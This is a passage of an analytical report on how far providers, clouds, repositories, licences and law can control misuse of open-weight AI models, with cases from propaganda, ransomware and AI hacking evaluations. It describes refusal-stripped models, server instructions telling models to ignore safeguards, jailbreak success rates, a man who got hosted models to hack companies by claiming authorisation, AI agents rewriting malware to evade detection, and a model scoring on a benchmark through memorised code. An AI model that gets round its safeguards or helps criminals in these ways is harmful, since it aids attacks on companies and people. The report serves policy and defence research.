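No provider monitors how a locally run model is used, but the companies that helped supply it usually keep some control. A repository stores the weights, a cloud company may rent out the machine, and the developer attaches a licence. How much these companies can do depends partly on the model's size.

### Large models and small ones

Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which is another word for weights. The memory needed to hold them is

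memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 1,488 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, but they still need 372 gigabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits and runs on an ordinary laptop.

Few people own hardware that can hold GLM-5.2, so many of its users pay a company to run the model for them or to rent them the machines. That company has their payment details and can close their accounts. Someone running the small model on a laptop doesn't depend on any such company. Outside control is therefore weakest over the least capable models and stronger over the ones that could do the most damage. This is somewhat reassuring for hacking, but not for fraud, where a small model may be all a criminal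 needs. It may also become less reassuring as small models improve.

### Running the model or renting out the machine

A company that serves an open-weight model sees every request and can act on misuse in the same ways as the provider of a closed model. But other companies can serve the same weights, so a customer who loses an account with one can buy access from another the same day. For a determined user, the safeguards are therefore only about as strong as those of the least careful company serving the model.

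The developer of an open-weight model often also hosts it as a service. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling services around them. A developer that does this can monitor its own paying customers. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse on hosted services as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded copies. This is a rough guide at best, because people who want to hide misuse have the most reason to avoid the developer's service.

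A cloud company that only rents out machines has much less information about how its customers use a model. It knows who is paying, which processors they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally monitor what their programs do. A criminal group and a small software company could both rent eight processors for a month and have identical bills. If someone complains about an attack from its network, the cloud company may learn of the problem and can then shut the machine down. But if the customer only writes fraudulent emails there and sends them from somewhere else, the complaint will go to another company.

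Some companies sell both arrangements, so knowing who the provider is doesn't tell you how much of a customer's use it can see. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, offers "serverless" access, in which customers send requests to a model that Microsoft runs, and "managed compute", in which the model runs on machines set aside for the customer.

### Servers that anyone can use

Some people run a model on their own machine and leave it open to the internet, often without meaning to. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from the user's own computer unless the user changes a setting. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne and the internet-mapping company Censys searched for Ollama servers that accept requests from strangers, and over 293 days they found 175,108 of them in 130 countries (SentinelLABS, *Silent Brothers*, 2026).

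Most of these servers were online only intermittently. More than a third appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. The servers mostly ran small models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Almost half advertised that their model could use tools, such as running code or connecting to other software. An intruder could make such a model act on its owner's systems, which SentinelLABS considers the most severe risk.

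An attacker who finds an open server can use its model without an account, a bill or a provider's checks, while the owner pays for the electricity. The requests appear to come from the owner's address. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about one in 900, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, although the researchers could see only instructions that the servers disclosed.

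These figures measure strangers' opportunity to use the servers. The scan didn't establish how many had done so or for what purpose. The figures are also a poor measure of total local use, because a scan doesn't detect models that accept requests only from their owners.

The scan does show fairly clearly where outside control ends. About 32 percent of the servers were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a machine or cut off its connection. Another 32 percent were on telecom and home networks, where security teams often have no contract or legal authority to intervene. The researchers couldn't determine the network type for 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on the method.

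### What Hugging Face removes

Unlike the companies above, a repository such as Hugging Face "hosts" models mainly by storing files for others to download. Its operator can see who uploaded a model, how they describe it and how often people download it. The operator can also delete the files, make users accept conditions before downloading, or close the uploader's account.

According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can permanently close the accounts of users who violate the policy.

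In the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company applies this policy. In July 2026, the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or the roughly equivalent "abliterated". In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, the site still hosted other unrestricted models from the same uploader, including another altered GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other accounts were also promoting models for attacks, and one claimed that its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

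The 6,500 tagged models made up roughly 0.2 percent of the site's approximately 3.27 million public models in late November. The tags don't show how capable a model is or what people do with it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply makes a model answer questions. Security professionals have legitimate uses for such models.

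The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. A model without refusals will write malware if asked, but it will also answer a novelist's questions about poisons. If Hugging Face removes only models advertised for attacks, an uploader can keep a model up by changing its description. If it removes every model without refusals, it will take away a research tool that skilled people can recreate anyway. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks mass distribution makes matters worse. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the article, adds that Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, wants ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

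Some models stay up even though they clearly violate the host's policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of such models on the site, with explicit file names, built to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. A search of file names would have found them, so they probably stayed up for lack of effort or staff.

Removing a model from one site may also just move it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies and deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. The reporter could trace them because two researchers at the University of Zurich had kept a list of the deleted models. But if 5,000 of 50,000 reappeared there,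 most did not, and the deletions may have made the rest harder to find.

Repositories have a simpler task when a file would harm the person downloading it. Hugging Face works with a security company that scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download. In November 2026, a researcher scanned all the site's public models and found five that hid a Windows program for taking over the user's computer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that a copy of one remained available through Ollama. Nobody disputes that such files should be removed, and the people who have them will want to delete them. Uncensored models are harder to deal with because people disagree about whether to remove them, and those who have copies will not want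 to delete them.

Distributors' decisions also feature in forecasts of much worse harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major event means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He expects the model involved to be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). On this prediction, a repository that leaves up a dangerous model could contribute to an attack much as a company that neglects its classifiers could, but the prediction doesn't establish which is more likely to do so.

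### What licences have achieved

A developer's main choices come before the weights are public, when it can filter dangerous material out of the training data or release the model in stages. Afterwards, the licence is its remaining formal control over other people's copies. Some licences include a usage policy that prohibits uses such as writing malware.

The documentation for most popular open-weight models does not mention a usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4 percent had permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21.2 percent referred to a usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, but neither their licences nor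 their documentation mentions it.

A developer that does have a usage policy would struggle to enforce it, partly because it can't sue over misuse it never sees. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user never agreed to and could reach only through a link. A permissive licence may also override a separate policy by granting the rights that the policy tries to withhold. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that these licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights at all.

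Some of these problems have practical solutions. According to IntuitionLabs, Microsoft requires customers to accept a model's licence terms before they use its serverless version, which makes it much harder for them to claim they never agreed. A licence can also give a repository grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, with its staff publicly citing a clause in the underlying project's licence.

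Licences probably have the most effect on businesses, which tend to comply because they fear legal trouble. But a business has to know which rules apply, and that information disappears as people modify models and upload the results. Xu, Ye and colleagues audited more than 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026). They found that evidence of a model's restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, where each step is one model made from another, so about a fifth of the evidence is left after three steps. A company could therefore break the original developer's rules without knowing they exist.

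Developers can also embed identifying marks in the weights, which may help investigators trace an altered copy to its source. Tse and colleagues note that people can remove these marks with some effort. Even an intact mark identifies only the model, not the person using it.

Licence terms are unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to commit fraud or break into a hospital's network.

### Whether the law can reach the copies

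Governments could require repositories and clouds to do what they now do voluntarily. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the United States should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He expects people who want a banned model to need a platform such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Some criminals would still obtain the model, but he compares the ban to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some people break the law. Ordinary companies would find a banned model about as unattractive as other products sold on the dark web.

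Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He argues that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that American export rules left published weights unrestricted because enforcement becomes impractical after publication. Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that export controls can still work if they target the right points in the supply chain.

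MacCarthy's case is strongest for repositories and for companies that serve models. Both know which models they offer, so an order to withdraw one would be easy to follow and to check. It would also end casual access, which matters if many would-be users lack the skill or patience to look further. His case is weaker for rented machines, because a cloud company that doesn't know what its customers are running can't easily find a banned model without inspecting every customer's machines. If a model fits on a laptop, a ban wouldn't stop people from running copies they already have.

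Foreign companies are the other gap, and MacCarthy considers them the real enforcement problem. American law can't easily make a Chinese repository such as ModelScope delete a file, or stop an overseas company from serving it. He proposes cooperation with China on narrow technical risks. China could act before publication, when restrictions have the most effect. In July 2026 its government was apparently considering export limits that would cover open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). But Webster (2026) observed the following month, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that people had been predicting a Chinese crackdown since January 2025 and that the releases had continued.

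## Whether blocked users move to local models

A safeguard on a hosted model prevents misuse only if the person it blocks doesn't then do the same thing another way. Switching to a local model matters most here, because no provider can find the user there and block them again.

### How switching undoes blocking

A simple formula gives the misuse that a provider prevents once some blocked users have switched:

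misuse prevented = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share who switch × how well the local model serves them)

The local model's effectiveness for blocked users is a number from 0 (useless for the job) to 1 (as good as the hosted model). Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts on a hosted model and the provider blocks 60 percent. If half of the blocked users switch to a local model that is 70 percent as effective, the provider prevents 1,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 390 attempts' worth of misuse. If all of them switch and the local model is just as good, the provider prevents no misuse, although it still records 600 blocked attempts.

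| Share blocked | Share who switch | How well the local model serves them | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 70% | 390 |
| 60% | 50% | 100% | 300 |
| 60% | 100% | 70% | 180 |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 585 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A good open-weight release therefore makes other companies' safeguards less effective. In the example, if the local model improves from 70 to 100 percent, the provider has to block 78 percent of attempts instead of 60 to prevent as much misuse as before. People who oppose open releases can cite this result, and so can people who think strict safeguards on hosted models mainly inconvenience honest users.

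The formula uses averages, which can hide how little blocking does to stop the most dangerous users. Suppose 540 of the 600 blocked people are casual users and 10 percent of them switch to a local model, while the other 60 are determined and 90 percent of them switch. If the local model is 70 percent as effective as the provider's, blocking prevents about 87 percent of the whole group's misuse but only 37 percent of the determined users' misuse.

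Whether blocked users can switch to local models depends on their skills and resources as well as their determination. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone programmer might get a small model running in an evening, while a fraud gang with money but no engineers might find it hard to run a large one.

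A local model also has to comply with a harmful request and answer it well enough to help. Models that comply are easy to get. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed 8,608 repositories of altered models and tested 20 of the models on unsafe requests. Unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests on average, and the altered ones complied with far more. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, reports that a benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism similarly found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models. Neither result shows that the answers were any good, so the main uncertainty is whether local models are capable enough to help.

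### A propaganda network with its own servers

CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network, is the best-documented case of an operation that runs its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 websites the network set up in roughly the first nine months of 2025, most posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU paid for the servers that run his models.

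Recorded Future concluded from several pieces of evidence that CopyCop very likely uses uncensored versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, though its investigators are less sure which versions. One CopyCop article still contained model output that gave January 2023 as the knowledge cutoff, which roughly fits a small Llama model from Meta. A login page for a program used to chat with self-hosted models appeared on a web address tied to Dougan. In a French television interview, his screen showed a script that called Ollama, the program for running local models. Dougan had also spoken of an "uncensored" Llama model and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune it.

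Dougan's case fits displacement only loosely. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and called for models without a Western bias. He was therefore avoiding hosted models because of what they would write, rather than because he had lost an account. The operators of Stop News, who did lose their accounts, went back to ChatGPT.

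Running its own models probably lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles somewhat. The model had trouble producing text in the format the websites needed, so several articles went online with its confused replies to the operators still in them. Recorded Future suspects that removing the model's refusals made it worse at following instructions.

But CopyCop used the model mainly to rewrite other outlets' news as filler, so that its sites looked real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or appeared on social media. The network's influence came mostly from faked videos and documents, which sympathetic influencers spread. Its stories regularly reached audiences on several platforms. An 8-billion-parameter model was good enough for filler, and much better models were available by 2026.

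### Images of child sexual abuse

Offenders who make sexual abuse images of children appear to prefer local models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on managing open-weight risks, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed. The foundation found that open models remain offenders' tool of choice because they work offline on the user's own device, with few if any opportunities to moderate or detect what they produce.

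These reasons match almost exactly the provider controls that local models lack, so this is the clearest evidence that some people choose local models to escape oversight. It is less informative about whether blocked users switch to local models, because it doesn't show how many offenders had first tried a hosted service. Safeguards on hosted models, however effective, don't affect people who use local models from the start.

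Local models also suit these users because image models run on ordinary computers. A hosted service can compare uploaded files with known abuse images, but no provider can do this when the model runs on the user's own computer.

### What a ransomware gang wrote in private

Criminals rarely say which models they use, but a leak in May 2026 exposed the internal chats of The Gentlemen, a gang that breaks into companies and demands ransoms. Check Point Research obtained what appears to be part of the material after someone briefly posted it on an underground forum.

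The security company KELA (2026) found that members of The Gentlemen gang discussed using Chinese or uncensored models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, for coding and other technical work. The gang's administrator said he had built a control panel with AI in three days, but warned that people still had to understand and correct what the model wrote. Ransom-ISAC, which also analysed the leak, reports that in April 2026 members shared an uncensored version of Qwen and the gang rented graphics processors for data analysis. According to Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise*, members discussed using such models to work through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files.

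VPN Central's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses Fortinet Exploits, AI Tools, and Custom C2* reports that the chats also mention hosted models, GPT and Claude, for writing to victims during negotiations. Hosted models suit this task because a polite message about a payment looks harmless and benefits from a model that writes well, whereas sending hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files through a hosted service would be expensive and would leave a record there.

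The Gentlemen seem to have chosen a model for each task, and OpenAI has observed other threat actors doing the same. A gang may therefore keep using a provider for translation after the provider blocks its malware requests. The formula leaves out this possibility because it treats switching as something a person does once.

Sophos, another security company, is more cautious about the leak. It sees only a potential use of AI, particularly DeepSeek, and considers it unclear how the gang used it. A model's name also doesn't show where it ran. For example, the members discussed Z.ai's own chat website, where Z.ai can see the requests. The uncensored Qwen and the rented processors are better evidence of local use.

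### Malware that calls a model

Some malware now queries a language model while it runs, for example to write new code or decide what to do next. It could use a local model without going through a provider, but most documented examples use hosted models.

PROMPTSPY, malware that takes over Android phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, but its operators had designed it so that they could remotely replace any cancelled Gemini keys. HONESTCUE, a program that downloads other malware, gets part of its code from Gemini. Google notes that HONESTCUE's requests probably wouldn't look malicious to someone who didn't know what the code was for.

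QUIETVAULT is malware that Google reported seeing in real operations in 2025. It steals developers' login details, then uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more secrets. This comes closer to running locally, but such tools often send requests to a hosted model through the owner's account, so QUIETVAULT isn't clear evidence of malware using a local model.

A practical reason for this pattern is that even a small language model takes up several gigabytes, which makes it hard to install unnoticed on a victim's machine. The attacker can run the model on a separate server instead, but defenders may spot and block that connection, since it attracts more suspicion than traffic to a well-known AI company.

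Attackers can also use an open-weight model without running it themselves. it-daily's *Compromised GitLab credentials* describes an extortionist whose AI agent used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to break into companies' code repositories. According to logs on the attacker's server, the model's fees were $0.40 to $4.00 per attack. The fees were based on the amount of text, which suggests that a company was hosting the model and could have closed the account. Fifty such attacks would cost $20 to $200, while renting enough processors to run a model that large for a month would probably cost much more.

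### Why many criminals stay with hosted models

Criminals who can't set up a model themselves can buy access to a service advertised as having no restrictions. Some of these services run on open-weight models. Cato Networks (2025) examined Nytheon AI, whose operators had collected several open models, compressed them to run on ordinary hardware and given them all the same instructions to ignore restrictions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models, cites earlier research that found criminals were increasingly building malicious services on such models.

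Xanthorox appeared to be another such service. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, its creator claimed that it used custom-built models on dedicated servers and didn't depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The creator also emphasized its privacy, which Trend Micro could not verify. Advertisements called it a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI".

In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox actually ran on several third-party and commercial AI products, including Gemini. Its operator had connected them with open-source software. Customers who thought they were avoiding the big providers had therefore been sending at least some of their requests to Google. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had identified as part of the service.

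Xanthorox is good evidence that criminals want a private model, since its creator evidently expected the promise to sell. It is also evidence that hosted models were better or easier to provide, because the seller used them despite the risk of losing access. Google drew a broader conclusion: threat actors struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones such as Gemini. (Downloading and altering someone else's model is much easier than developing one, so this doesn't rule out local use.)

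Criminals have reasons besides quality to stay on hosted models. Stolen keys and resold accounts make these models cheap, sometimes at a victim's expense, and users need no special hardware. People who can't write their own jailbreaks may soon be able to buy them. Greig, a reporter at The Record, quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, who sees a market emerging for jailbreaks as a service. A blocked user with a little money may therefore find it easier to stay on a hosted model than to switch to a local one.

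Even well-funded groups have kept using hosted models. A Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Such a group could surely afford to run a large open-weight model, so it probably thought Claude was worth the risk of exposure.

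### Whether this changed during 2026

The reasons for staying with hosted models weakened during 2026, but little public evidence shows that many criminals left. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group still found state-linked hackers and criminals seeking anonymous access to the premium versions of commercial models. The Gentlemen's chats and the DeepSeek extortion agent show that criminals used open-weight models that year, but the gang also discussed hosted models, and the agent probably ran on a hosted model.

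The main obstacle for hackers was the limited ability of local models. That obstacle shrank when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues think significantly increases the hacking abilities available to malicious users. But running such a model well still takes expensive hardware. Reports on misuse usually appear months after the events, so if hackers moved to local models in the autumn, few published investigations would show it yet.

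Whether blocked users move to local models also depends on the type of harm. Makers of abuse images seem to have preferred local models for years, and propagandists can manage with small ones. Evidence up to the summer suggests that hackers use hosted models for the most demanding work but are moving particular tasks to local models.

### The blind spot in provider data

Most published cases of misuse come from companies that host models. When a banned user disappears, these companies can't tell whether the person gave up or moved to a local model.

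Suppose a provider bans 100 operators and 30 return to its service. The provider's records would be the same whether the other 70 gave up or moved to a local model. If all 70 gave up, the bans ended 70 operations, but if they all moved to a local model that is 70 percent as effective, the bans prevented only 21 operations' worth of misuse.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminals had been planning to break into many systems at once through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker didn't know about. Their script bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the criminals before they used the script.

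From the code alone, Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the script. The script contained long teaching-style comments and an invented severity score, and it was laid out like a textbook example. Language models are also good at finding this kind of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose. Traditional scanners tend to miss such errors because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data.

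Google didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini. They could have used another company's hosted model or a local one. A company hosting the model might have had records of the work and a chance to interrupt it, but no such records would exist for a local model. The style of the code can show that a model wrote it, but is little help in determining where the model ran.

Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the providers, such as leaked chats, seized computers and mistakes in published text. They can also run decoy servers. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators who had taken over its decoys, which looked like other people's self-hosted AI systems. Two used them to power automated hacking frameworks, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. This confirms that some people exploit the kind of open servers SentinelLABS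 had counted, but three cases on decoys can't show how many people do so.

Each of these methods is better at finding careless users than careful ones. CopyCop published articles that still contained its small model's replies, and the criminals with the zero-day didn't remove the comments from their script. A more careful user with a more capable local model would leave fewer traces. Investigators may therefore find a smaller share of local misuse as the models improve, and the cases they find will tend to make local models look less capable than they are.

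## The release of GLM-5.3 as a test

GLM-5.3 is strong at hacking and anyone can run it unobserved, so its release is the closest thing so far to a test of whether losing provider-side controls is dangerous. The test is imperfect because hosted models were also getting better at hacking in the same months, and nobody can know what that autumn would have been like without GLM-5.3.

### From June to August

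Z.ai published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 worried security researchers because it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued that the danger came from private use, in which criminals could direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in.

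Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. KrASIA reported that until then, only selected partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. The partners included Chinese universities and security companies, and early trials found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026)).

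A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

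GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. On the model's Hugging Face page, Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not intend to more than double its score at exploiting them. The Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in one month, though some of those will be repeat or automated.

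### How far behind the closed models

One way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to count the months between an open model's release and that of an earlier closed model that performs about as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2. It tested the model on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest were suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest to an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

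The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The institute therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

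UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. The simulated network also had no active defenders. However, the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may have slightly underestimated those models. A full run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

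The gap matters because it gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. But GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute warned that its result didn't show whether open models would make similar jumps.

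CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, shows how large that jump was. It includes ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and score points for how far they get. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. In July, a joint British and American test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was also reassuring. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 on average.

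This reassurance lasted only a few weeks. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, close to the figure CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two organisations used different set-ups, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 (24.4 percent) was only slightly higher than CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

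Anthropic's comparison supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. Blanco (2026), writing on a web-hosting company's blog, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. As a competitor, Anthropic has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate how close a rival's free model came to matching its own restricted one.

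By August, however, the best closed models had improved. On another exploitation test in Z.ai's table, with 869 tasks and a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and the best closed model solved 293.

Long attacks remain a weakness. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives models scenarios in which each stage depends on the previous one. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of them. It often completed the first stages but failed to build on them. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

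Irregular also found a reason to be careful with scores for discovering flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs. Parts of the original code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on private software that was not in its training data. Closed models also use memorized code, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

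AsiaOne reports that the American government estimates GLM-5.3's overall lag in hacking at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months.

### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's refusals with 30 clearly malicious requests, both with and without well-known jailbreaks, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. GLM-5.2 also accepted all of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. Wording probably explains much of the difference between CAISI's two results, since building an attack on a known flaw is also ordinary security research. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers with the refusal training intact, and notes that its results are therefore a lower limit on how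 easily people can misuse the model.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These are Anthropic's figures about a competitor's model, but Irregular's tests support them. In those tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

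The lower figure is not very reassuring. If each attempt independently has a 64 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries twice has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and no provider notices a failed attempt.

Hosted models don't always refuse either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He showed little skill and often gave only vague instructions, but he told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks that the man could now do the same with a small local model, and that governments should focus on defence because they can't keep such models from criminals.

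The case is weaker evidence about today's hosted models, because both models involved were already several months old and OpenAI has since made its safeguards against hacking much stricter.

### The predictions

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in "something like six months". He said every ransomware gang could then find and exploit flaws cheaply, "without leaving traces for law enforcement to find". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took nearly the opposite view in early October, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He returned to this claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

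| | Expected result of a freely available model this strong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos, April | All ransomware gangs gain a cheap way to find and use flaws, and police lose the trail | Gangs still lack the skill or hardware, or police still trace them |
| Lambert, early October | More incidents, but a speeding-up of existing trends rather than a sudden change | Widespread failures of public infrastructure |
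| Lambert, 30 October | A costly, turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it handles software | The same, or a period of calm |

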